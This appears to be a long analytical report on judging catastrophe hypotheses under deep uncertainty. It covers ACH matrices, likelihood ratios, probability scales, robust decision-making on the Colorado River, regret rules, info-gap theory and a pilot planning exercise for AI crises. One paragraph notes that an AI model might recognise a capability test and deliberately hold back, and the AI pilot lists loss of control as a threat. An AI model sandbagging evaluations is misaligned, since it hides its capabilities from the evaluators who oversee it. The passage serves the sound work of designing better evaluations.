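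| Hazard | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |

Both groups rank AI first as a cause of extinction and engineered pathogens last as a cause of catastrophe. They disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and about which hazard ranks second for extinction. An agency could reasonably use the two shared judgements and treat the rest of the ranking as undecided. It should also check whether the ranking changes when it leaves out any one expert or adjusts the weights. Even if the ranking stays the same, it reflects only opinions, and both groups could be making the same mistake, as the glaciologists did on two of their test questions.

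## Testing competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Experts who agree may all be wrong for the same reason, so an agency also needs a way to check opinions against evidence. This is especially hard for intelligence analysts, because their evidence is patchy and the people they study may have faked some of it. Analysts also have to guard against confirmation bias, in which they settle on an explanation early and collect facts that support it without noticing that the same facts fit other explanations equally well.

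Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to prevent this. It became widely known through his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

### Heuer's matrix

The book's chapter on the technique, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, and then lists the evidence, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. The analyst then draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks whether each item, taken one at a time, is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst discards items that fit all the hypotheses. A high temperature, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

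The analyst then reads down the columns and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, reports on all the hypotheses instead of only the favoured one, and names future events that would change the conclusion.

Suppose a country builds a biological plant in a remote valley and refuses to explain it. The plant might make vaccines, make weapons, or develop defences against other countries' weapons. An analyst has five items of evidence.

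| Evidence | Vaccines | Weapons | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plant has high-security laboratories | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Soldiers guard it | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| An engineer who fled abroad describes a hidden production hall | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| An allied intelligence service reports a hidden production hall | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
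| Inspectors visit at short notice and find no trace of weapons | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The analyst sets aside the laboratories because any of the three kinds of plant could need them. Of the remaining evidence, three items count against vaccines, two against defence and one against weapons, so the analyst favours the weapons hypothesis.

### Likelihood ratios

A Bayesian would ask how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Dividing the probability under one hypothesis by the probability under another gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the item should shift opinion between them:

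odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For the plant, the probabilities might be as follows.

| Evidence | If vaccines | If weapons | If defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-security laboratories | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Soldiers | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The engineer's story | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The inspectors find nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the allies got their report from the same engineer. It then repeats evidence the analyst already has, so it is left out of this table. An analyst who didn't know this would count the engineer's story twice by multiplying in the same probabilities again. Assume that before seeing any evidence, the analyst thought vaccines 60% likely, weapons 10% and defence 30%.

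| | Vaccines | Weapons | Defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the evidence | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After, with the engineer counted twice | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| After, with the engineer counted once | 36% | 10% | 54% |

Counting one man as two sources more than triples the probability of weapons. Such double counting has happened with real intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied.

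Removing the duplicate from Heuer's matrix leaves one item against weapons and one against defence, so counting inconsistencies gives a tie. But the count ignores how strong each item is. The engineer's story shifts the odds towards weapons by a factor of five, and the inspection shifts them towards defence by a factor of nine, so together they favour defence by almost two to one.

Some versions of ACH grade each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). This helps a little, but the analyst still adds up only the negative grades. A hypothesis with grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore ranks below one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, even though most of the evidence strongly supports the first and has almost no bearing on the second. This is a serious flaw when assessing catastrophe hypotheses, because it favors vague ones. The claim that an AI developer's model "may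 be dangerous in some way" conflicts with almost no observations, so it would rank above a precise hypothesis that had passed several tests and failed one.

Heuer warned that the count was only a rough ranking, and that analysts must make the decision themselves rather than take it from the matrix. He also suggested that they could write in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis were true. An analyst who does this needs only the starting probabilities to complete the Bayesian calculation.

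For many catastrophe hypotheses, nobody can supply credible starting probabilities. Likelihood ratios are still useful, because people who disagree about the starting probability may agree on how far a piece of evidence should move them. Suppose one adviser puts hypothesis A at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 100. A finding that is ten times as likely if A is true as if it is false should move them to about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 11. They still disagree widely about A, but they can agree that the finding is worth having, and an agency can use that agreement to decide which research to fund.

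### Experiments with analysts

A 2004 US law made structured techniques compulsory in intelligence work, and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) became a standard part of analysts' training in the US and Britain, although almost nobody had tested it. The most detailed evidence now comes from one experiment with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to take a half-day course in ACH and then use it, and let the others work however they liked.

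All the analysts received the same puzzle, in which a captive belongs to one of four fictional tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the captive, and how common each trait is in each tribe. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the Conda tribe a 46% chance, the Dengo 31%, the Bango 15% and the Acanda 8%.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work.

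| | ACH group | Untrained group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which facts discriminate | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH got analysts to think about which evidence mattered, but they were no better at finding the answer. One likely reason is that its instructions do not mention starting probabilities. The 12 facts about the captive fit the Acanda slightly better than the Conda, and the Conda are more likely only because there are six times as many of them. An analyst who ignored the population shares could therefore do everything else correctly and still choose the least likely tribe.

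Many in the trained group also didn't follow the method. Only five based their conclusion solely on inconsistent evidence, as the training required, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was in some ways better because it discarded less information. They also found that a UK Ministry of Defence handbook departs from Heuer's version by having analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under a hypothesis and then add up the scores. This is closer to Bayes' rule, although the likelihoods should be multiplied rather than added.

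*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyzes the probabilities that the same 50 analysts also gave for each tribe. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

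Such totals should concern anyone who keeps a list of catastrophes, because people tend to give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. In an earlier experiment by Mandel, students' estimates of the chance of a terrorist attack added up to 2.4 times as much when they judged attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by others separately. If an agency splits an entry on its list, the danger may therefore seem to have grown.

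Correcting the analysts' probabilities arithmetically improved their accuracy much more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each person's four probabilities to the nearest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses 5 points. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent slightly increased the error.

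Part of this gain came from making the answers less extreme. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have been wrong by 13.5 points on average, which beats the typical analyst even after the correction. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But the averaged analysts had an error below 13.5 points, and larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random answers. The analysts evidently had some knowledge that averaging made easier to detect. Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three people, so even a small agency could use the technique.

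The correction works only when exactly one of the hypotheses must be true. It suits the question of what a mysterious plant is for, but not a list of catastrophes, because several or none of them could happen.

Defenders of ACH can fairly object that the puzzle did not test the technique's supposed strengths. The analysts received a complete list of hypotheses and reliable evidence, so they had no chance to think of an overlooked explanation or suspect deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is plausible but unproven, because Heuer designed ACH to handle some of that mess. A sample of fifty people is also too small to detect a modest benefit or harm.

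Other tests are smaller or no more encouraging. A 2008 experiment with 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without experience of analysis, but not in those with some. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants showed no bias towards guilt with or without ACH, and those assigned to use it apparently didn't apply it properly. There seem to be no published tests with intelligence analysts from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have started to apply the technique to machines, and *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models think of hypotheses, includes ACH among the analytical skills it describes.

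The evidence supports keeping the matrix for finding and discarding information that fits every hypothesis equally well, but not for deciding which hypothesis is true by counting inconsistencies.

### Starting from the event

ACH can test only the hypotheses in its matrix, and analysts may leave one out because they think it too unlikely. High-impact/low-probability analysis, a technique in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, is meant to bring such hypotheses back. Without first judging whether the event will happen, the team assumes that it does and works backwards to how it could have come about. The team then looks for signs that would show each of these sequences was under way, and for anything that might change its course.

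Suppose a team assumes that a deadly epidemic began with a virus from the plant in the valley. Somebody must have taken the virus out of the plant, and that person or someone else must have released it. The person who took it was most likely an employee with access, so the team asks why an employee might steal it. One possible reason is that the government has stopped paying its scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried about this kind of risk and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. They could justify the expense without estimating how many scientists would otherwise have sold their skills.

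The causal screening described earlier starts from a hypothesis and looks for a step that cannot happen. Working backwards from the event is better at finding possible routes to it than at ruling them out. If a team finds a believable route, the event deserves some attention, but if it finds none, the event may be impossible or the team may have failed to think of a route. A vivid route can also make the event seem likelier than it is, so here too the people who write the route should not also estimate the event's probability.

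The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid, gives some reason to make the effort. It draws on a senior analyst's review of more than two dozen events that surprised major intelligence services between 1939 and 2010. Clear and timely reports rarely preceded these events. Analysts were also reluctant to warn because they feared crying wolf, annoying their superiors or upsetting a consensus. An exercise in which everyone has to assume that a disaster occurs makes it easier for a junior analyst to raise the possibility of one. The training aid also recommends "premortems", in which a team assumes that its current assessment is wrong and tries to explain why.

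However, the review covered only surprises, so it doesn't show how often similar warning signs came to nothing. An agency therefore can't use it to decide how many of its imagined disasters to take seriously.

### Words for probabilities

Analysts usually express likelihood in words, which readers interpret differently. Heuer thought "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA. The US and UK governments have since settled on scales that tie each term to a range of probabilities. The American scale is in the directive *ICD 203*, and the British one is called the probability yardstick.

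| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

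US intelligence analysts would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", which could matter when the two governments share a report. On the scale climate scientists use, "very likely" starts at 90%, compared with 80% on the US intelligence scale.

American analysts also state their confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Confidence is separate from likelihood, but the two can't be combined freely. NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because such poor evidence can't justify near certainty.

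A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments complains that the American scale requires analysts to make overly fine distinctions, and that only a tiny percentage of those assessments used it. The first complaint seems overstated, since most of the scale's ranges are at least 15 percentage points wide.

The scales are too coarse at the low probabilities that matter most for catastrophes, as are the bands of a risk matrix. Hypothesis A's whole range fits within the British "remote chance", and almost all of it is below 1%, where the American scale has no term. Separate terms for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would reveal disagreements about such dangers but would not help resolve them.

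### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind described a way to avoid such arguments in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, Vice-President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond.

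Part of this is sensible, because proof that terrorists have a nuclear weapon might arrive only when they use it, and a 1% chance of losing a city justifies a great deal of effort. But by the inequality p > C / (rL), 1% is the right threshold only when C is a hundredth of rL, the harm the measure would prevent. A cheap measure, such as interviewing the scientists, is justified at a much lower probability, while a war that might kill as many people as the bomb requires a much higher one.

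Treating a 1% chance as a certainty becomes unworkable when many hypotheses reach that threshold. Suppose a government faces 100 independent hypotheses, each with a 1% chance of being true. On average one of them is true, so responding to all of them as certainties means mounting about 99 full responses to threats that don't exist. If the government can mount only ten, this rule gives it no way to choose, because it treats every threat above the threshold as certain and so gives one with a 90% chance no priority over one with a 1% chance.

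All 24 risks in the Delphi study of AI passed the 1% mark, even with new safeguards, so a government that followed the doctrine would have to plan for 24 catastrophes as if each were certain.

The doctrine can also require opposite actions. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hostile state will give terrorists a weapon unless it is invaded, and a 2% chance that an invasion would cause it to do so. Treating both as certain would require the government both to invade and not to invade. The result also depends on how threats are listed, since a 3% threat divided into four equally likely routes becomes four threats of 0.75%, none of which reaches the 1% threshold. Applying the rule also requires judging whether a probability is above or below 1%, which often nobody can do.

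### When analysts find nothing

Cheney's rule was partly a response to the real problem that a lack of evidence may mean very little. India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence. An official review found that analysts had seen no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer thought they had confused an unproven hypothesis with a disproved one. He recommended that anyone about to write that there is no evidence for something first ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if it were true.

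Likelihood ratios show how much less a lack of satellite evidence counts against a test if India hides its preparations. If satellites would spot open preparations 95% of the time, seeing nothing cuts the odds of a test by a factor of 20. If India hides its preparations and satellites would spot them only 10% of the time, seeing nothing cuts the odds by only a tenth. Heuer found it hard to imagine that ACH would not have made analysts more alert to Indian deception. That is easier to say in hindsight, but ACH would at least have put hidden preparations in their own column, where the lack of evidence would count little against them.

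Novelty can weaken the evidence in the same way as concealment. No mirror bacterium has caused an epidemic, but nobody has made one, so the absence of epidemics is equally likely whether mirror bacteria are deadly or harmless. An analyst should leave this evidence out of the matrix. The survival of old white dwarfs, by contrast, is strong evidence against dangerous black holes, which would have destroyed them.

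Tests for dangerous AI capabilities can have both problems. If a model fails to break into a computer during a test, it may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the test and held back. The result distinguishes between these hypotheses only if the testers have some reason to think they would catch a model that was holding back. A test may also miss a capability that nobody has thought to measure.

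Heuer advised analysts to keep an unproven hypothesis alive until they had disproved it, or at least had searched systematically for evidence and found none. No search can disprove a claim of perfect concealment, so an agency that strictly followed the first half of this advice would never shorten its list. The second half is more practical, provided the search would probably have found evidence if the hypothesis were true. If inspectors would detect a hidden weapons programme 90% of the time, a clean inspection cuts the odds of one tenfold. Paying for better inspections may therefore do more to settle such a hypothesis than further argument about the evidence already in the matrix.

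## Choosing measures that work across many scenarios

Even after investigating a hypothesis, an agency may not know whether it is true, but it may still know which measure to buy, because one measure can help in many scenarios. For example, a health ministry could fund sewage testing for unfamiliar pathogens without deciding whether a natural coronavirus, an engineered virus or a laboratory leak deserves the most worry, because the testing could give earlier warning of all three.

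A ministry that ranks measures instead of hypotheses doesn't need to know how likely each scenario is, but it does need to estimate how much harm each measure would prevent if that scenario occurred. This is often easier. For example, nobody can give a credible probability for an engineered pandemic, but epidemiologists can estimate how many days of warning sewage sampling would provide if one began.

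In conventional planning, the parties first agree on how likely each future is, and an analyst then calculates the best measure for that forecast. If the parties can't agree, the work stalls, and opponents of a measure can attack the forecast without discussing the measure. Robust decision-making starts with the proposed measures and looks for the scenarios in which each would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

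The approach grew partly out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the campaign. The modellers declined and said their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what anyone could learn from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. One answer is that a planner can run such a model under thousands of assumptions and see which ones would make the plan fail. This reveals a failure only if the model includes the mechanism that would cause it.

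### Testing plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, have fallen to historic lows in a drought that began in 2000, and the main rules for operating them expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had to propose new rules without knowing how much water the river would carry. Jerla (2025) explains in *Colorado River Operations & Post-2026 Status* that the bureau chose an approach that does not assign probabilities to particular future conditions.

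Robust decision-making begins with the participants stating their goals, their options, the uncertainties, and the model that connects them. One of the Bureau of Reclamation's goals, for example, is to keep the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet, 10 feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate power. The bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final environmental study, compares six options. They differ in several ways, including how deeply they would cut deliveries downstream in a shortage. Arizona, California and Nevada normally receive 7.5 million acre-feet a year between them (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The cuts would stop at 0.6 million if the government took no new action, but could reach 3.0 million under one of the stricter options.

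The analysts then test every option in many scenarios. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), an appendix to the draft study, describes 400 possible futures for the river's flow, drawn from five sources.

| Source of the flows | Futures |
| --- | --- |
| Records from 1988 to 2023, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Newer climate models | 64 |
| A statistical model with a drying trend and large swings between years | 100 |
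| A severe drought of 1576–1600, with its years in random order | 50 |
| Older climate models, with wet and dry spells patterned on the distant past | 150 |

Average flow in these futures ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. The river has averaged 14.6 million since 1906 and 12.4 million since 2000. The bureau kept every future from the first three sources and used an algorithm to pick the other 200. At each step, the algorithm added the future that differed most from those already chosen, based on features such as the average flow in the driest five years. The bureau wanted the set to cover as many kinds of trouble as possible, including floods, since very wet years can force a dam to use its spillway. A forecaster would instead concentrate on the flows that seem most likely.

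The next step is to find out where each option fails. The Bureau of Reclamation measures robustness as the percentage of futures in which an option meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in a given share of months. This percentage doesn't show why an option fails in the other futures, so the bureau also looks for the flow conditions in which each option is likely to fail.

### Scenario discovery

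With hundreds of runs and dozens of uncertain inputs, people can't find those conditions by eye. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, describes scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the runs for sets of conditions that may lead to unacceptable results. The scenarios come out of the analysis, whereas in most planning somebody writes them before it begins.

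A common version of the algorithm starts with a box that contains every run. It shaves a thin slice off one side of the box, choosing the slice that most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain, and then repeats this. A box might end up as "average flow below 12 million acre-feet and demand above today's". Analysts judge it by two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

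density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software guide, works through an example with 882 runs, of which 89 have the outcome of interest, treated here as failure. A box around all the runs has 100% coverage but only 10% density, so it doesn't show which conditions lead to failure. The algorithm finds a box that holds 45 runs, all of them failures. Its density is therefore 100%, but its coverage is only about 51% (45/89) because the other 44 failures happen under other conditions.

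That box also restricts six inputs, which makes it hard to describe to a minister. A looser box that restricts only two inputs and has a density of 70% might be more useful. A density of 70% means that 70% of the runs in the box failed. Neither box's density is a probability, because the analyst decided which runs to make.

Once planners know the conditions in which an option fails, they can revise it and test it again. Often they add a step to take only if those conditions begin to appear, as in the adaptive pathways of the next section. After publishing its draft, the Bureau of Reclamation added a new preferred option, which allows cuts of up to 3.0 million acre-feet to protect the dams. The option also replaces a single set of rules for about 20 years with a ten-year framework, under which the government would normally issue new rules every two years.

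None of the options works in every scenario. The final study concludes that there are several ways to balance storage against deliveries if conditions improve, but that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs. The bureau didn't need a probability of drought to discover this. A city that depends on the river can conclude that no operating rule will protect it completely and look for other sources of water.

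Supporters of robust decision-making also hope that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a measure. The seven Colorado River states failed to reach a consensus after years of talks, and the Bureau of Reclamation adopted the framework without one. But the states disagreed largely about who should give up water, which better analysis of uncertainty can't settle, so the case is weak evidence about whether the method helps people who disagree only about probabilities. The method's own practitioners have called for more thorough evaluation of how much it improves decisions.

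### Worst case, regret and satisficing

After testing options against many scenarios, the agency must still choose one. Suppose it can afford only one of three measures, and analysts have estimated the deaths, in thousands, that would still occur with each measure in each of three scenarios.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst loss | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
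| A | 10 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 85 | 20 | 60 | 85 | 75 |

The worst-case rule picks the measure whose worst loss is smallest. That is B, with 50.

Minimax regret chooses the measure whose largest regret is smallest. A measure's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the loss of the best measure for that scenario. In scenario 1, A is best with a loss of 10, so B has a regret of 40 − 10 = 30 and C has a regret of 75. In scenario 2, C is best, and A has a regret of 70 and B a regret of 30. In scenario 3, B is best, and A and C each have a regret of 25. The largest regrets are therefore 70 for A, 30 for B and 75 for C, so the rule again chooses B.

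So B ranks first under both rules, and nobody has had to estimate the probability of any scenario. Suppose a colleague then proposes a fourth scenario in which B performs badly.

| Measure | Loss in scenario 4 | Worst loss, scenarios 1–4 | Maximum regret, scenarios 1–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| C | 30 | 85 | 75 |

With scenario 4 added, C has the smallest worst loss and A has the smallest maximum regret. B, which had won under both rules, now has the largest worst loss and ties for the largest maximum regret, even though scenarios 1 to 3 haven't changed. The choice still needs no probabilities, but it depends on whether the agency includes scenario 4.

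Satisficing means setting a limit on losses and counting the scenarios in which each measure stays within it. With a limit of 50, B passes in all of the first three scenarios, while A and C pass in one each. With scenario 4 included, B still leads with three passes out of four, against two each for A and C. The count is steadier because one new scenario can change it by only one. But the result depends heavily on the limit. If it is 60, all three measures pass in three scenarios out of four and the rule can't choose between them. The count also ignores how badly a measure fails, so a loss of 95 counts the same as a loss of 61. That is a serious omission for catastrophes, so an agency that satisfices should probably also set a much higher limit that no measure may exceed in any scenario the agency takes seriously.

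Regret also behaves oddly, because it depends on which measures are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes measure D, which loses 5 in scenario 2 and 100 in every other scenario. D has a maximum regret of 90, so the rule would never choose it. But D's small loss in scenario 2 raises A's regret there to 85, and A falls from first place to behind B and C. Someone could therefore defeat A by proposing a measure that nobody would adopt.

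Analysts often try more than one rule to see whether the answer changes. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Their economic model had 30 uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 combinations of inputs that were as varied as possible but still reproduced the growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. Projected emissions for the middle of the century still differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax and subsidies together did well on both maximum regret and the number of futures in which regret stayed low. Agreement between the rules makes the result more convincing, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the one model that produced all the futures.

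### Do scenarios smuggle in probabilities?

The scenario 4 example supports an old complaint about these methods, that analysts who claim to avoid probabilities put them back in when they choose the scenarios. In the lecture notes *Deep Uncertainty*, Doss-Gollin (2024) observes that a robustness score depends on the range of scenarios and treats choosing that range as equivalent to choosing a probability distribution.

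The complaint is correct for scores that count futures. If an analyst reports the percentage of 400 futures in which a plan succeeds, each future has a weight of 1 in 400. The drying model on the Colorado supplies 100 of them, so it has a quarter of the weight, while the replayed records have 9%. The bureau also made a judgement about what is likely, probably a sensible one, when it removed 996 very wet futures from a pool of 5,600 before sampling. It found the high flows dubious and did not want them to make the final set wetter.

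Such judgements can change a score. Suppose a plan succeeds in 240 of 400 futures, or 60%. If the analysts add 100 wet futures in which it also succeeds, its score rises to 68%, although neither the plan nor the river has changed. Prairie (2021), in *Changing Climate*, warned water managers that the percentage of model runs in which a reservoir falls too low depends on which set of flows the modellers use.

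Under worst-case rules, by contrast, adding ten copies of scenario 2 to the table doesn't change any measure's worst loss or maximum regret. But a single extreme scenario can overturn the ranking, and its effect is the same whether its chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

A plan's score depends on which futures the analysts tested, so it is best to also report the conditions in which the plan fails. If a plan fails whenever average flow stays below 12 million acre-feet a year, that is true whether the analysts tested ten such futures or a hundred. Readers can compare the 12 million with the recent average of 12.4 million and decide how worried to be. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Affected Environment and Environmental Consequences* (2026) defends its charts on the grounds that they let readers use their own judgement about likelihood.

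This reply mostly works, but someone still has to choose a reference for readers to compare the conditions with. The bureau includes the drying model as a reference in every chart of this kind. Median flow in that model falls from 13.4 million acre-feet a year in the period to 2039 to 12.1 million in the 2050s. A reader who sees only this reference may start to regard a drying river as the normal case. But the bureau does explain that it chose this model because planners have to reckon with the present decline continuing, and a critic can ask for a different reference.

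Another reply is to work out how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that scenario 4 in the table has a probability q and that the other three share the rest equally. The expected losses, in thousands of deaths, are

A: 53.3(1 − q) + 20q

B: 41.7(1 − q) + 95q

C: 55(1 − q) + 30q

B has the lowest expected loss if q is below about 13%, and A has the lowest if q is above that. An agency whose advisers put the probability of scenario 4 anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 20 can therefore choose B without resolving their disagreement, but it can't if some of them say 30%. The calculation assumes that the other scenarios are equally likely, so the agency should repeat it with different weights to see how much the 13% threshold changes.

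The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought that experts should state probabilities. In 2002 he criticised the IPCC for publishing emissions scenarios without them. He argued that if experts decline to say which scenarios are likely, politicians and campaigners will make their own assumptions and pick the extremes that suit them. He calculated that the chance of warming passing 3.5°C by 2100 ranged from less than 25% to nearly 40%, depending on the assumptions. Lempert replied that people with opposed interests will not accept a single set of probabilities, and that a policy designed for one forecast can fail badly if the forecast is wrong.

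Schneider's position is strong when the disputed range is that narrow. A measure worth its cost at 25% is also worth it at 40%, so stating the range is enough to decide on the measure. The position is much weaker for hypothesis A, whose range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. Even there, an analyst should disclose an opinion that affects the choice of scenarios. Anyone who leaves out scenario 4 because they consider it practically impossible should say so in writing and identify the step in its causal pathway that they think is blocked. Anyone who wants to include it should have to show that it passes the same screening as the other three.

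### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which RAND lists among the methods for deep uncertainty, tries to avoid the problem of choosing a list of scenarios. Its inventor, the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, has the analyst start from a best estimate and a limit on acceptable loss. The analyst then asks how wrong the estimate could be before a measure breaks the limit. The measure that tolerates the largest error is the most robust:

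robustness = the largest h for which the loss stays within the limit at every value within h of the estimate

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap theory examines only values near an estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate of a new disease's incubation period is 5 days. Measure A works for any period from 3 to 7 days, so its robustness is 2 days. Measure B works from 4 to 20 days, but its robustness is only 1 day because it fails for periods just under 4 days. Info-gap theory prefers A, although B works over a range four times as wide. Sniedovich also argued that the method is the familiar worst-case rule applied within a region of varying size, not a new theory of uncertainty.

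If doctors have already traced a hundred cases, the estimate of 5 days is probably close and A may well be the better choice. But the objection is hard to answer when the estimate is a guess based on a different virus, and most catastrophe hypotheses rest on guesses of that kind. For them, an analyst should test measures across the whole plausible range, even though this means deciding where the range ends.

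### Planning for common consequences

All the methods so far need an estimate of what each measure would achieve in each scenario. The Bureau of Reclamation has a detailed model of its reservoirs, but no government has a comparable model of a war, a pandemic and a cyber attack. Planners therefore often take the simpler approach of grouping scenarios by their consequences. A solar storm, a cyber attack and a hurricane can all cut off a hospital's electricity. A generator helps in each case, and the hospital can buy one without knowing which of the three is most likely.

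The UK has organised part of its preparation this way. The 2026 National Risk Register adds information about consequences that several risks share. In its National Capabilities Assessment, the Cabinet Office checks internally whether the government could cope with the reasonable worst cases in its planning assumptions. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team searched it for weaknesses as an opponent would. A parallel programme examines local capabilities such as evacuation and shelter, flood response and coping with excess deaths.

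The results of the national assessment are not public. The Cabinet Office reports that it is dealing with "systemic findings" but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how well prepared the country is.

Planners can find consequences that scenarios share only among the scenarios they have, as Britain's lack of plans for mass testing before COVID-19 showed. The Cabinet Office is now considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes to its method due from 2027. Considering several scenarios should help more than refining the scores.

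Planning for consequences also favours response over prevention. The hospital's generator, for example, would not prevent a cyber attack. This bias is tolerable for a power failure, because people can repair the damage afterwards, but not for a catastrophe that would leave few survivors. Mirror bacteria might at first have some of the same consequences as other epidemics, and hospital beds would help with those, but they would not restore an ecosystem. For such hypotheses, an agency has to look for measures that would interrupt several causal pathways before the harm begins, such as controls on who can order dangerous genetic material.

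### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot in August 2026 that applies capability planning to AI. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. They used grids for these classes to produce about 28 scenarios. They then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do. Each pairs an action with a target. For example, containing a model's deployment could mean cutting off access to a dangerous system.

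For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, or gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could put it into use in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3, giving reasons before the scores. Mengesha and colleagues kept the scale coarse because they thought a reliable ranking would be more useful than finer but noisy scores.

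Under each decision rule, a capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it meets the rule's conditions. The answers are not added into a single total.

| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if it |
| --- | --- |
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
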